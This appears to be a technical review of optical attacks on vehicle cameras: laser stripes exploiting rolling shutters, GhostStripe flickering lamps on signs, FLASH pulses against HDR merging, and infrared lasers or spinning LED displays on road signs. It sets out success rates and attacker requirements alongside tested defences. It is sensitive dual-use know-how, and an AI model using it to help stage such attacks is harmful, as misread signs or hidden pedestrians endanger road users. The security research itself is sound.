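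The researchers also overlaid stripes on the camera images of a simulated car. It ran Pylot, an open-source driving program, in the CARLA driving simulator. A pedestrian or a cyclist crossed the road ahead, and the researchers repeated each scenario 50 times without the attack and again with it:

| Road user and detector | Collisions without stripes | Collisions with stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, SSD | 5% | 67% |
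| Pedestrian, Faster R-CNN | 5% | 47% |
| Cyclist, SSD | 15% | 65% |
| Cyclist, Faster R-CNN | 0% | 97% |

The car braked noticeably later when the stripes were present. These collision rates probably overstate the danger to a car that detects pedestrians with several sensors. The simulated car had a lidar, but Pylot used it only to locate the car, so it couldn't reveal a pedestrian the camera missed. The simulation also assumed that the laser could reach the lens of a moving car, and it ignored any reaction by the auto-exposure loop.

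### Coloured stripes over traffic lights

Stripes in random places can make recognition software miss objects, but they are less suited to making it misread a signal. In *Rolling Colors* (2022), Yan, Xu and colleagues used a laser to lay a coloured stripe over the traffic light in the camera's image, so that the software would mistake red for green or green for red.

Tests covered two recognition systems and five cameras in emulated and real-world set-ups. The highest success rate was 30% for making red look green and 86.25% for making green look red. These maximums don't show how well the attack would work on a typical camera. A car that mistakes red for green could drive into crossing traffic. Mistaking green for red is more likely to cause a sudden stop, which is dangerous mainly if another vehicle is close behind.

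Yan and colleagues report that the attack worked on a moving vehicle from more than 40 metres away, in successive frames. That is more than four times the longest range Kühr and colleagues gave for attacks in the sensor layer. A car at 50 km/h takes about 2.9 seconds to cover 40 metres, and the attacker would have to keep the laser on the lens for that whole time.

### Keeping the stripes on a moving sign

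An attacker who lights a road sign instead of the camera doesn't have to aim at a moving lens. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents GhostStripe, a system that shines a flickering LED lamp onto the sign. The flicker is faster than the 50 to 90 cycles per second that human eyes can follow, so people see only a slightly brighter sign, while a passing camera records coloured stripes across it.

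A single misread frame may do no harm, since a car photographs the same sign many times and commercial sign readers can filter out brief errors. If the software reads "no entry" in one frame and "speed limit" in the next, it could also detect the inconsistency and hand control to the driver. Guo and colleagues therefore aimed for what they call a stable attack, which produces the same misreading in frame after frame.

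This is difficult because stripes tend to drift through the picture. The lamp in the earlier example flickers through 1,000 cycles a second. A camera that takes 30 frames per second starts a new frame every 33⅓ cycles, so the stripes move by a third of a cycle, or 12 rows, between frames. They stay still only if a whole number of cycles passes from the start of one frame to the start of the next.

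Even if the stripes stay still in the image, they can end up off the sign, because the sign moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. With the camera used in the road tests, a sign 75 centimetres high covers about 94 rows from 32 metres away and 300 rows from 10 metres. A pattern that fits the distant sign would cover less than a third of the near one. GhostStripe uses a roadside sensor to measure the car's distance, calculates where the sign appears in the camera's image, and stretches the pattern to fit.

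The result also depends on when the lamp starts its pattern. If it starts at a random moment during a frame, the stripes may hold still but sit too high or too low on the sign. The sign-recognition system may then give a different answer from the one the attacker intended. To place the stripes correctly, the attacker needs to know when the camera begins each frame.

### What access the attacker needs

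The system has two versions. GhostStripe1 needs no contact with the car. It holds the stripes steady but can't control their position on the sign, so the attacker can't choose which wrong sign the car detects. GhostStripe2 adds a small sensor clamped around the camera's power wire. The current in the wire rises briefly once per frame, and the sensor signals each rise to the lamp by radio. This lets the attacker choose which wrong sign the car detects, though not every combination of real and wrong signs works.

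Someone would have to install the sensor on the car beforehand. Guo and colleagues suggest that a dishonest mechanic could do this during maintenance. Needing the sensor limits GhostStripe2 to a particular car, whereas GhostStripe1 could in principle affect any passing car with a suitable camera.

For both versions, the attacker must know the camera's frame rate, resolution, sensor size and focal length, and be able to estimate its exposure time. The attacker also needs the recognition network itself, or at least a working copy to test patterns on. The researchers call using such a copy "black-box" access, but it requires much more than a strict black-box attack.

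### Results on the road

For the road tests, the team mounted a Leopard Imaging camera behind the windscreen of a car. The Chinese company Baidu uses this model in the reference design for its Apollo driving system, so it is closer to actual vehicle equipment than the cameras in the earlier laser and LED experiments of Sayles and Köhler. For sign recognition, the researchers combined a public object detector with a classifier they had trained on German road signs, rather than using Baidu's software. The classifier read every sign correctly when the lamp was off.

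The car drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h on partly cloudy days, and the camera could see the whole sign from 32 metres down to 10. The extended journal version, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, compares the two versions with simpler attacks. The last column gives the share of frames that the classifier assigned to a single wrong class. For GhostStripe2 this was the intended answer, "priority road", which tells drivers that they have right of way:

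| Attack | Frames misread | Frames with the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1 | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe2 without tracking the car | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe2 | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

Apart from the 89.5%, these are averages over several drives. The often-quoted success rates of 94% for GhostStripe1 and 97% for GhostStripe2 come from the best runs. The figures for the two full versions also depend on the attacker knowing the network's internals. When the researchers could only test patterns on a working copy of the network, GhostStripe1 caused errors in 73.4% of frames and GhostStripe2 produced the intended answer in 82.4%.

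The attack depends heavily on timing and tracking. Without timing control, the system misread the sign in more than half the frames, but its answers kept changing. GhostStripe2 without tracking worked only while the sign happened to be in the right part of the image.

The attack weakened with distance because less lamplight reached the camera and the sign covered fewer rows of the image. When the sign first came into full view, the classifier misread it in 77.6% of frames and gave the attacker's intended answer in 46.7%. Within 25 metres, it misread the sign in more than 97% of frames and gave the intended answer in more than 80%. An exposure of 1/1000 of a second blurs each stripe over about 33 rows of this camera, which is a third of the sign's height at 32 metres and a ninth at 10 metres. A telephoto lens is more vulnerable than a wide-angle one because it makes the sign cover more rows.

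Laboratory tests on a one-tenth-scale model confirmed that exposure time matters. At exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, GhostStripe2 worked over the whole range of distances. At 1/500 it worked reliably only at distances equivalent to less than 17.5 metres at full size, and at 1/250 it never produced the intended answer. Guo and colleagues argue that vehicle cameras usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur, but they base this on a general photography guide, and the right exposure for a car at dusk may be considerably longer.

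Sunlight was the other main limit. The success rate fell as the researchers made the laboratory lamps brighter, and they say an attacker would have to avoid signs in direct sun, where light levels can exceed 100,000 lux. Signs with a reflective coating were also harder to attack from a distance in bright conditions. Success also depended on the sign's shape. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, GhostStripe1 caused errors in 54.8% of frames for a triangular "yield" sign, compared with 89.8% for a stop sign. When the attacker had only a working copy of the network, it never succeeded against the "yield" sign.

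Raising the car's speed to 20 and then 30 km/h made no clear difference, but the team didn't test higher speeds. The attack weakened when the researchers used stripes designed for one classifier against another, especially with GhostStripe2. A real attacker might have to do the same, because they may not be able to obtain the network in a commercial car. The tests show that a sign can be misread steadily, but they didn't include driving software that acted on the wrong answers, so they don't show that a car would fail to stop.

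### Changing the shutter

A global shutter prevents the stripes because every row collects light over the same period. Köhler and colleagues point out that the laser would still brighten the whole image, which amounts to an ordinary blinding attack. Similarly, a coloured lamp on a sign could still tint the entire sign, but it couldn't produce stripes on it.

A global shutter costs more than a rolling shutter because its chip needs storage to hold the signal from every pixel until the sensor can read it out. Cars already on the road would need new cameras, and their recognition software might need adjusting to the different images.

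Another defence keeps the rolling shutter but reads the rows in a random order. A flash that normally brightens a band of neighbouring rows would then affect isolated rows across the image. An attacker who doesn't know the order can't draw a chosen pattern, and software could estimate a damaged row from the undamaged rows around it. Guo and colleagues mention this defence without testing it, and Yan and colleagues also propose a redesign of the rolling shutter.

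Reading the rows in random order would require new sensor electronics. It would also make a car crossing the picture look ragged at the edges, rather than slightly slanted as with an ordinary rolling shutter, because neighbouring rows could be read up to 30 milliseconds apart. Software would have to realign the rows before a detector could use the image, and the detector might also need retraining.

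### Looking for stripes in software

Software can compare each frame with the previous one and raise an alarm if too much has changed. Köhler and colleagues tested this with three standard measures of image similarity. In one setting, with the threshold high enough to avoid false alarms, one measure caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of stripe attacks. Thin stripes add little to the large changes between frames during normal driving.

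They had more success adding a few layers to the object detector itself. Its first layer already responds to edges and simple patterns, so they trained the extra layers to recognise stripes from that layer's output. The extra layers classified 98.8% to 99.6% of 3,560 test frames correctly, depending on the network, and changed the processing time by less than 1.5% on average. However, the stripes in the training and test images came from the same surveillance camera. False alarms ranged from none to 11, and the test frames were equivalent to only about two minutes of video at 30 frames per second, so even a low error rate could mean frequent alarms on a long drive.

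Another detector, built by Guo and colleagues, measures how much the sign classifier's answers vary within 45 frames rather than examining the images. It easily detected stripes made without timing control. But when its false-alarm rate was kept below 0.2%, it missed GhostStripe2 in 73.3% of trials and GhostStripe1 in 55.6%. A stricter threshold cut the miss rate for GhostStripe2 to 30.3% but raised the false-alarm rate to 5.3%. GhostStripe's steady stripes keep the classifier's answers consistent, which makes the attack both more dangerous and harder for this detector to catch.

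The journal version adds a defence called GhostBuster, which tries to recover the original sign. It first looks for colour boundaries that run straight across the cropped image of the sign. Most real signs have few such boundaries, apart from their top and bottom edges, which the program ignores. In road-test images, this method found 95.9% of the striped signs and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. A neural network trained for the same task made no errors on simulated images but found only 73.8% of the striped signs from the road.

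When GhostBuster finds stripes, a second network redraws the sign without them. The researchers trained this network on clean signs and simulated stripes. With the redrawn images, the classifier recognised 70.8% of the signs it had misread. The network also slightly changed the colours of clean signs, but the classifier still read them all correctly, so a false alarm should do little harm.

Over whole drives, GhostBuster kept errors below a fifth of the frames in only 52.9% of trials, including the 5.8% in which it eliminated every error. In the remaining 47%, the classifier still misread at least one frame in five. The researchers ran GhostBuster on recordings of their earlier drives, so the stripes were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about the defence might use softer colour boundaries that are harder to find.

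Detection and restoration together took 24.4 milliseconds on an Nvidia computer of a type common in automated vehicles. That uses most of the 33 milliseconds between frames, so Guo and colleagues suggest running the restoration only every few frames while the car alerts the driver. GhostBuster also deals only with stripes on signs and would need changes to protect traffic-light recognition or pedestrian detection.

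Extra cameras could help, since a pattern timed for one camera usually fails on another with different specifications. The benefit depends on how the car combines their images. When Baidu's Apollo system reads traffic lights, it gives priority to its telephoto camera and keeps the wide-angle one as a backup. If a car read signs in the same way, an attacker could target the telephoto camera, which is also the more vulnerable of the two. The car could also use a detailed digital map to predict which signs should appear, but such maps are expensive to maintain and may lack temporary signs at roadworks.

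## High dynamic range: when the exposures being merged disagree

Temporal high dynamic range (HDR) capture merges short and long exposures on the assumption that the lighting stays constant, so that the exposures differ only because of their length. Pulsing light can break this assumption, whether it comes from an ordinary LED lamp or an attacker. HDR is still a useful defence against attacks that use steady light.

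### How several exposures become one image

Domeke and colleagues cite exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds as representative of some commercial sensors, though 50 milliseconds is too long for a camera running at 30 frames per second. If a dark patch of road yields 2 electrons per millisecond in each pixel, these exposures collect about 1.6, 12.5 and 100 electrons. Dividing each number by its exposure time gives 2 electrons per millisecond, so the exposures agree.

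A common method combines them in a weighted average:

$$\hat{\varphi} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, I_j / E_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $I_j$ is the reading from exposure $j$, $E_j$ its exposure time, $w_j$ its weight and $\hat{\varphi}$ the estimated light. Readings that are saturated or mostly noise get little or no weight. The long exposure is the most useful on the dark road because its random variation is about 10 electrons in 100, compared with 3.5 in 12.5 for the middle exposure. For a headlamp, only the short exposure may be usable. Tone mapping then compresses the merged result into the smaller brightness range of an ordinary image.

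Researchers who need accurate HDR images check their lamps for flicker first, but a car has no control over the lamps it passes. Hanji, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *HDR4CV*, built a collection of test scenes for vision software by merging 13 exposures, each twice as long as the one before, from 0.2 to 819.2 milliseconds. The lighting had to stay constant across all the exposures, which took more than 1.6 seconds, so they used a high-speed light meter to confirm that none of the lamps flickered at frequencies up to 8.9 kilohertz.

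### A lamp that flickers 100 times a second

Many LED headlamps, brake lights and electronic signs flicker to save power. Suppose one lights up for 0.2 milliseconds, 100 times a second. A 50-millisecond exposure always covers five pulses, but a 0.8-millisecond exposure overlaps a pulse only about one time in ten, because it has to start within a 1-millisecond window in each 10-millisecond cycle.

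The two exposures therefore record different brightnesses for the lamp. The lamp is on for 2% of the long exposure. The short exposure usually records no light from it, but when it catches a whole pulse, the lamp is on for 25% of that exposure. The lamp's pixels will probably saturate in the long exposure, so the software has to rely on the short one, and the lamp looks dark in about nine images out of ten. At exactly 30 frames per second, the camera would record the lamp in every third frame or in none, until the timing of the camera and lamp drifted apart.

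Velichko (2024), in *Super-Exposure Pixels Mitigate LED Flicker in the Most Demanding Automotive Environments*, writes that flicker may cause software to misread the colour of a traffic light or the number on an electronic speed sign, or to overlook a brake light. A driver who sees flickering headlamps on a rear-view display may also mistake an ordinary car for an emergency vehicle.

### Keeping LED lamps visible

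LED flicker mitigation techniques make a pulsing lamp appear steadily lit in the image. Exposing for at least one full flicker cycle can do this, as with mains-powered lamps, but in daylight such a long exposure would saturate an ordinary pixel.

Split pixels avoid this problem because one of their two detectors is smaller and less sensitive. If it has a hundredth of the large detector's sensitivity, as in the design that Liu and colleagues simulated, it collects as much charge in 10 milliseconds as the large one does in 0.1 milliseconds, so it can stay exposed long enough to catch a pulse without saturating. Another method switches the small detector on for many short periods spread across the exposure. STMicroelectronics presented a sensor of this type in a talk, according to Harvest Imaging's conference report *AutoSens 2016 in Brussels*.

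Velichko works for Onsemi, which sells a third solution called super-exposure. Each pixel has a large store for the charge that overflows from its detector, so a single long exposure can record both bright and dark areas. His paper gives its dynamic range as 150 decibels in one passage and 120 in others.

Single-shot HDR, which includes split pixels and super-exposure, avoids the time gap between exposures. When both detectors of a split pixel collect light over the same period, a pulse reaches both, and their readings match after the software corrects for their different sensitivities.

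In a split pixel, the small detector takes up space that the large one could use in the dark, and light arriving at an angle affects the two differently, which can distort colours. Velichko adds that split pixels generally use more power, and that their image quality can fall above 100°C, and often above 80°C. He is comparing them with his own company's product, so these criticisms need independent confirmation.

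A sensor labelled split-pixel or super-exposure may still take several separate exposures. *A 1280x1080 4.2µm Split-diode Pixel HDR Sensor in 110nm BSI CMOS Process*, by Willassen, Solhusvik and colleagues, presents a split-pixel chip that uses three. Domeke and colleagues cite it for a long exposure of 43 milliseconds and a short one of 0.043 milliseconds, so a pulse could easily fall within the long exposure and miss the short one. Onsemi's super-exposure sensors also have a conventional multiple-exposure mode, which Velichko recommends for the most difficult scenes because it reaches 140 decibels or more of dynamic range.

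Newer chips are designed to run HDR and flicker mitigation at the same time. According to Driving Vision News' *Sony to launch industry first CMOS image sensor for car cameras* (2024), Sony's ISX038 keeps a wide dynamic range while doing both. The chip works with Mobileye's EyeQ 6 processor for driver assistance. To tell whether a particular car is exposed to attacks on temporal HDR, a tester would still need to know which mode the carmaker has selected.

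### How HDR recovered a hidden stop sign

Kühr and colleagues tested HDR as a defence against blinding. They placed a real stop sign 10 metres from their Raspberry Pi camera and put a commercial laser rangefinder just below it, pointing at the lens. They then ran an object detector on three images: one without the laser, one with the laser, and one with the laser and HDR switched on.

| Object | Score without laser | Score with laser | Score with laser and HDR |
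|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign above the laser | 0.9996 | not detected | 0.9895 |
| Second stop sign, for reference | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9995 |
| Building wrongly labelled as a train | not detected | 0.9923 | 0.9672 |

HDR restored the hidden sign almost to its original score. A steady laser affects every exposure in proportion to its length, so the exposures still agree, and a short one can record the sign before its pixels saturate. The green and blue channels improved most. Much of the red channel stayed saturated, as expected with a red laser.

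The false train remained, however, and software that acted on it could brake for an obstacle that wasn't there. HDR also reduced this camera's finished image to a quarter of its usual number of pixels, which could make distant signs harder to recognise. The test covered only one scene, one laser and a stationary camera, so it shows that HDR can defeat a blinding attack but not how often it would.

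In the same paper, Kühr and colleagues warned that improvements in image quality could create weaknesses for attackers to exploit. Two years later, Kühr helped find such a weakness in HDR.

### How extra light can darken the picture

Domeke and colleagues call their attack FLASH, short for "Fusion-Level Attack by Saturating HDR". The attacker shines regular pulses of light at the camera so that some exposures receive more of it than others. The attacker doesn't need to know the exposure times or synchronise the pulses exactly with the camera.

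In the earlier example, the dark road yields 2 electrons per millisecond. If a pulse falls only within the long exposure and adds 300 electrons, the reading rises from 100 to 400. That implies 8 electrons per millisecond, while the other two exposures still imply 2. If the software weights all three equally, it estimates 4, twice the true value. When this happens over much of the image, tone mapping may treat the whole scene as brighter than it is and darken the picture too much.

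A stronger pulse saturates the long exposure, and the software may then discard it. The best remaining reading of the dark road is 12.5 electrons. A pedestrian who reflects a fifth less light than the road then differs from it by 2.5 electrons instead of 20, which is less than the random variation of about 3.5 electrons. The pedestrian can disappear into the noise even if the finished image shows no glare.

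Some cameras blend the best-exposed parts of each picture without estimating the light. Domeke and colleagues argue that pulses also disrupt this method, by making the choice of the best parts unstable and reducing the contrast between objects and their background. Commercial cameras don't output their individual exposures, so the researchers could not observe which of these failures occurred.

### Seven cameras and a flashlight

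For the laboratory tests, the team placed seven cameras two metres from a commercial flashlight in a dim room. The cameras were an iPhone 16 Pro, a Kodak compact camera, two home-security cameras from Wyze and onn, and three Raspberry Pi cameras. The team tested the eighth platform, comma.ai's comma 3X driver-assistance device, separately in a car.

The researchers recorded each of the seven cameras under four conditions: no added light, continuous light, light flashing at random frequencies, and FLASH's regular pulses. The continuous light was as bright at the camera as the FLASH source. These controls help separate the effect of timing from the effect of brightness.

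A frame counted as severely dark if its average brightness was at least 50% below that of the matching control frame, and as extremely dark if it was at least 80% below. The table gives the share of such frames under FLASH:

| Camera | Severely dark, against continuous light | Extremely dark, against continuous light | Severely dark, against random flashing | Extremely dark, against random flashing |
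|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.1% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0% | 0% | 19.7% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, without HDR | 27.0% | 1.0% | 30.3% | 6.3% |
| Kodak, onn and Raspberry Pi AI cameras | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cameras responded very differently. Half of the iPhone's frames were extremely dark, yet its median frame was about three times as bright as under continuous light. The Kodak and the Raspberry Pi AI Camera also produced much brighter pictures under FLASH than under continuous light. The onn camera's picture darkened only slightly overall, but the contrast between the test target and its background fell by 48.8%.

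The Wyze camera provides the best evidence that timing matters. In all ten FLASH trials, it automatically turned on its spotlight or infrared lighting, as it would in the dark. It never did so in the ten trials with continuous light or the ten with random flashing.

"Extremely dark" can be misleading, though, because the continuous light used as a control brightened the scene. In one comparison, the Wyze camera's median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under continuous light and 9.0 under FLASH. The FLASH picture was 87% darker than the control but only about 20% darker than the scene with no added light.

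The Raspberry Pi HQ camera raises a more serious doubt. It ran without HDR and so had no exposures to merge, yet 27.0% to 30.3% of its frames were severely dark under FLASH. Domeke and colleagues accept that strong pulsed light can disturb cameras without HDR. One possible reason is that the auto-exposure loop reacts to the light.

They point out that extreme darkening was much more common on the iPhone and the Wyze camera. But under random flashing, the HQ camera's rate of 6.3% was close to the Module 3's 8.0%. Comparing the same camera with HDR on and off would test the cause better than comparing different models.

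### A traffic cone in front of a parked car

In the outdoor test, a comma 3X ran openpilot in a parked car. The researchers placed the flashlight 3 metres directly in front of the camera because that position favoured the attack. They recorded a traffic cone, a speed-limit sign, a pedestrian and the open road, with the pulses on and off.

In 23 of 100 frames, the cone's part of the image was severely dark compared with the ordinary scene. That baseline makes the figure easier to interpret than the laboratory rates. In the worst frame, the contrast between the cone and its background, measured relative to the variation in brightness within each of them, fell by 90.8%. But the darkening was intermittent, and in the median frame the cone was more than three times as bright as normal.

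The sign and the pedestrian both became brighter, and neither darkened severely in any frame. Glare and a dark horizontal band hid other parts of the road. A rolling shutter can also turn pulsed light into horizontal bands, so merging exposures may not explain everything in these pictures.

The openpilot display normally showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under FLASH it showed neither. The researchers did not observe openpilot's internal decisions, so the missing path could mean that the software had lost track of the scene or that it had correctly stopped offering a path. Because the car was parked, the test could not show whether openpilot would have braked, steered or handed control to the driver.

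### Why the attack works best at night

Domeke and colleagues used a simulation to separate the effects of distance, aim and surrounding light. At 4 metres in the dark, the weakest simulated lamp reduced the picture's brightness by 15.1% and the strongest by 80.2%. In daylight, the same lamps brightened the picture instead, by only 0.7% to 3.5%. Even at the closest distance, the daytime effect stayed below about 8%.

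The attack also weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres and when the lamp pointed away from the camera. The effect on the iPhone fell with distance too. In a dark room, FLASH raised the median brightness of its images by 60.6 units at 2 metres but by only 12.6 at 8 metres.

A little background light had an even larger effect. The iPhone's median brightness rose by 60.4 units in complete darkness, but fell by 6.1 at 27 lux and by 4.5 at 239 lux, which is still dimmer than sunset. Medians may not reflect occasional dark frames, but these results suggest that an attacker would do best on an unlit road, close to a stationary or slow-moving car.

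### Rejecting the exposure that doesn't fit

If a pulse corrupts only one exposure, the camera can try to leave that exposure out of the merge. Domeke and colleagues built a filter that measures the brightness of each exposure before the merge and compares it with a clean or recent reference. If an exposure differs too much from the reference, the filter removes it or gives it almost no weight.

The filter was tested on simulated night scenes with a short, a medium and a long exposure, where only the long one was corrupted. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. It reduced the median error in the finished image's brightness from 60.46% to 12.60%.

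Correcting the brightness doesn't necessarily restore lost detail. In the dark-road example, rejecting the long exposure leaves the same 12.5 electrons as before, and the pedestrian is still hard to distinguish from the noise. The researchers did not measure whether a detector found more objects after the repair. They also did not test pulses that corrupted several exposures at once, which would leave the filter with less reliable data.

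Harmless changes in lighting could cause false alarms. A car leaving a tunnel or passing an emergency vehicle may record exposures that disagree, and rejecting one could make the picture worse. An attacker who keeps the pulses running might also corrupt the recent frames the filter uses as its reference.

The filter has not yet run in a commercial ISP, because these products don't give researchers access to the separate exposures. The manufacturer would have to build it into the sensor or the ISP, whichever merges the exposures. It would also need to be much faster. The prototype, which the researchers had not optimised for speed, added a median of 108.85 milliseconds per image, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames per second.

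Domeke and colleagues suggest randomly shifting the timing of the exposures slightly so that regular pulses couldn't keep hitting the same exposures, but they did not test this. The shifts could interfere with other software that expects frames at fixed times. Single-shot HDR would avoid the gap that FLASH exploits, but it requires a suitable sensor, and a strong lamp could still cause flare.

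## Infrared light, heat and lens effects that people do not notice

Drivers and passers-by may notice a bright lamp pointed at a car, but they can't see infrared light. Many image sensors record it, so an attacker can use it to change how a road sign looks to a camera while people see an ordinary sign. An attacker can also alter the image without attracting much attention by causing reflections inside the lens, putting tape over it or, if the camera is thermal, using a hot object.

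### Why infrared light looks magenta

A photon can free an electron in silicon only if it carries enough energy, and its energy falls as the wavelength gets longer:

$$\text{energy in electronvolts} \approx \frac{1240}{\text{wavelength in nanometres}}$$

Silicon can respond to photons with at least about 1.1 electronvolts of energy, which means wavelengths up to about 1,100 nanometres, although it absorbs light only weakly near that limit. Human vision ends at around 760 nanometres. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) describe typical vehicle image sensors as sensitive to near-infrared light from 780 to 1,000 nanometres.

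Infrared light can appear magenta in a camera image. An electron adds the same charge to a pixel whether visible or infrared light freed it, and the red, green and blue filters over the pixels all let some near-infrared light through. Cameras also usually amplify the red and blue readings more than the green ones, to make white objects look white. If infrared light adds 50 to all three readings, and the camera then multiplies red by 2, green by 1 and blue by 1.6, the infrared light ends up adding 100 to red, 50 to green and 80 to blue, which makes magenta. The exact colour depends on the sensor and can also be red, purple or orange.

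Most commercial cameras have a cut-off filter that blocks infrared light, but some vehicle cameras omit it to see better at night. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, write that manufacturers seldom disclose which cameras lack the filter. Based on earlier research, they believe the Tesla Model 3 lacks it.

### Three ways to use infrared light

In that earlier research, *I Can See the Light* (2021), Wang, Yao and colleagues aimed infrared LED light directly at the camera. Sato and colleagues explain that this could create false objects and disrupt how a car maps its surroundings and works out its own position. *The Invisible Danger*, an article from the car-security company VicOne, lists fake traffic signals as another possible effect. The attack required a 30-watt source at 12 metres, and the attacker had to keep it pointed at a lens that was probably moving.

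The later studies put the infrared light on the road sign instead, so the attacker doesn't have to follow the car:

| | Wang and colleagues | Sato and colleagues | Kühr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared source | LED light aimed at the camera | Laser spot on a sign | Spinning LED display in front of a sign |
| What people could notice | The lamp unit | The laser unit at the roadside | The spinning blades, which look almost transparent |
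| Range | 12 m from lamp to camera | Up to 25 m from laser to sign | Up to 20 m from sign to camera |
| Hours of operation | Probably best in dim light | Night and dim daylight | Dusk and night |
| Access needed | Continuous aim at the lens | Line of sight to the sign | Contact with the sign beforehand |

### A laser spot on a road sign

A laser beam stays narrow over long distances, whereas light from an LED spreads out and is hard to detect in daylight. When the beam hits the slightly rough surface of a sign, the scattered light waves interfere and form speckle, a grainy patch of bright and dark dots. A camera that doesn't filter out infrared light can record this patch from different positions on the road.

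Sato and colleagues simulated spots of different sizes, strengths and positions, and used a search program to find those that most reduced the recognition software's confidence in the correct answer. An attacker would need a similar camera and a similar recognition system that outputs confidence scores, but would not need to know the network's internal design.

In a room lit to 100 lux, the chosen spots fooled every recognition system tested, every time. Randomly placed spots never fooled three of the four systems tested on a stop sign, and fooled the fourth in 20% of attempts. Random spots worked more often on speed-limit signs, succeeding in 10% to 100% of attempts. The researchers think this is because the purple patch contrasts more with a white sign than with a red one.

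The driving tests used two automotive cameras, one of them from Leopard Imaging. The car approached from 12 metres away at 5 to 13 km/h. With the Leopard camera and its Onsemi sensor, the software misread the stop sign in 85% to 100% of frames at night and 80% to 100% by day, depending on speed and the network. It misread the speed-limit sign in at least 99% of frames.

The daytime tests took place at about 982 lux, a small fraction of the light at a clear midday, so they don't show that a roadside laser could overcome direct sunlight. Even at that level, attacking a stop sign took 226 milliwatts with the laser 1.5 metres away, compared with 45 milliwatts from 3 metres at night, though the two figures are for different networks. The 25-metre range comes from a separate test with a speed-limit sign, and the attack failed beyond that distance.

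The attack can also depend on the camera's distance from the sign. A spot designed for 6 metres hid the stop sign from the YOLOv3 object detector at that distance, but the detector still found the sign at 4, 5 and 7 metres.

Sato and colleagues tested an existing defence, PatchCleanser, which covers different parts of an image in turn and accepts an answer if the results agree. In one setting, it certified a wrong answer for an average of 54% of the attacked images. Covering part of a sign can change its meaning. For example, a 35 mph sign with part of the "3" hidden may look like an 85 mph sign. Their own detector, which looks for the colour and grain of laser speckle, found 96% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.7% of normal images. It would probably miss infrared light from LEDs, which doesn't produce the same speckle.

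### A spinning infrared display

Kühr and colleagues mounted infrared LEDs on spinning blades. In one turn, the blades sweep out a disc, and a camera that collects light throughout the turn records the whole disc at once. Shops use similar displays with visible light for advertising. For the complete pattern to appear in a frame, the exposure time must satisfy

$$t_{exp} \geq \frac{1}{f_{rot}}$$

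where $f_{rot}$ is the number of turns per second. A shorter exposure records only part of the pattern. With the 16-millisecond exposure that Liu and colleagues used for a dark road, the display has to turn about 63 times a second. At the 200 microseconds that Köhler and colleagues measured on a cloudy day, it would have to turn 5,000 times a second, which is 300,000 revolutions per minute. This is why the attack is limited to dusk and night. A rolling shutter makes little difference once the exposure is long enough, because every row then collects light for a full turn.

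The researchers placed a display 30 centimetres across in front of real signs, at positions they had chosen by simulation. They filmed 30-second videos with a small camera module that had no infrared filter and was not made for cars. Two networks trained on German road signs, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small, then classified every frame. Daytime tests took place indoors. For the night tests, two car headlamps lit the sign, aligned as on a compact car. The table shows the share of frames misread when the display formed a full disc:

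| Sign and network | Conditions | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | Indoors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ResNet-50 | Night | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | Indoors | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | Night | 73.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | Indoors | 3.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 56.0% |
| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | Night | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
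| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt small | Indoors | 4.1% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt small | Night | 87.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both networks read the signs correctly when the blades spun with the LEDs off, so the infrared light caused the errors. The attack was stronger at night because the camera increased its exposure, which made the LEDs more prominent. But when the display showed two separate sectors instead of a disc, ConvNeXt small misread the stop sign in only 0.2% of night frames at 15 metres. The researchers explain that the exposure in that test was shorter than one turn of the blades, so the camera didn't capture the shape properly.

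The researchers also tested the recordings on other networks, bringing the total to 12. Most misread the signs at 10 metres or more, but several read the stop sign correctly at 5 metres. An attack that fails at 5 metres can still be dangerous, because the car may recognise the sign too late. Faster R-CNN detected the stop sign behind the full disc in every frame at all four distances. Placing the display partly over the "S" of "STOP" instead of at the chosen spot weakened the attack at 10 metres, where ResNet-50 misread only 5.3% of frames, but the network still misread every frame at 20 metres.

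In a test with a moving car, the researchers attached a 15-centimetre display to a speed-limit sign in an indoor car park and drove towards it at up to 10 km/h. Over five runs, five of the seven networks misread between 59% and 98% of frames, while the other two misread between 23% and 64%. The infrared display offers little control over colour, and the attacker can't reliably choose which wrong answer a network gives. In the tests with stationary cameras, the most common wrong answer was "no vehicles".

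### What an infrared filter blocks

Kühr and colleagues tested the filter by photographing the display with and without it, using the same type of sensor. Both networks misread every image taken without the filter and correctly classified every image taken with it, with an average confidence of about 93%. The filter should also stop the attacks by Wang and Sato, which depend on unfiltered cameras, but it would have to block the full near-infrared range, since Sato and colleagues succeeded with lasers at 780, 830 and 980 nanometres.

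The disadvantage of an infrared filter is poorer vision in the dark. In the comparison by Kühr and colleagues, the filtered picture was visibly darker because the filter blocked infrared reflections from the surroundings. They didn't measure how many more pedestrians or obstacles a car would miss as a result. Some security cameras move their filter aside at night, but a car that did this would lose its protection when the spinning display works best.

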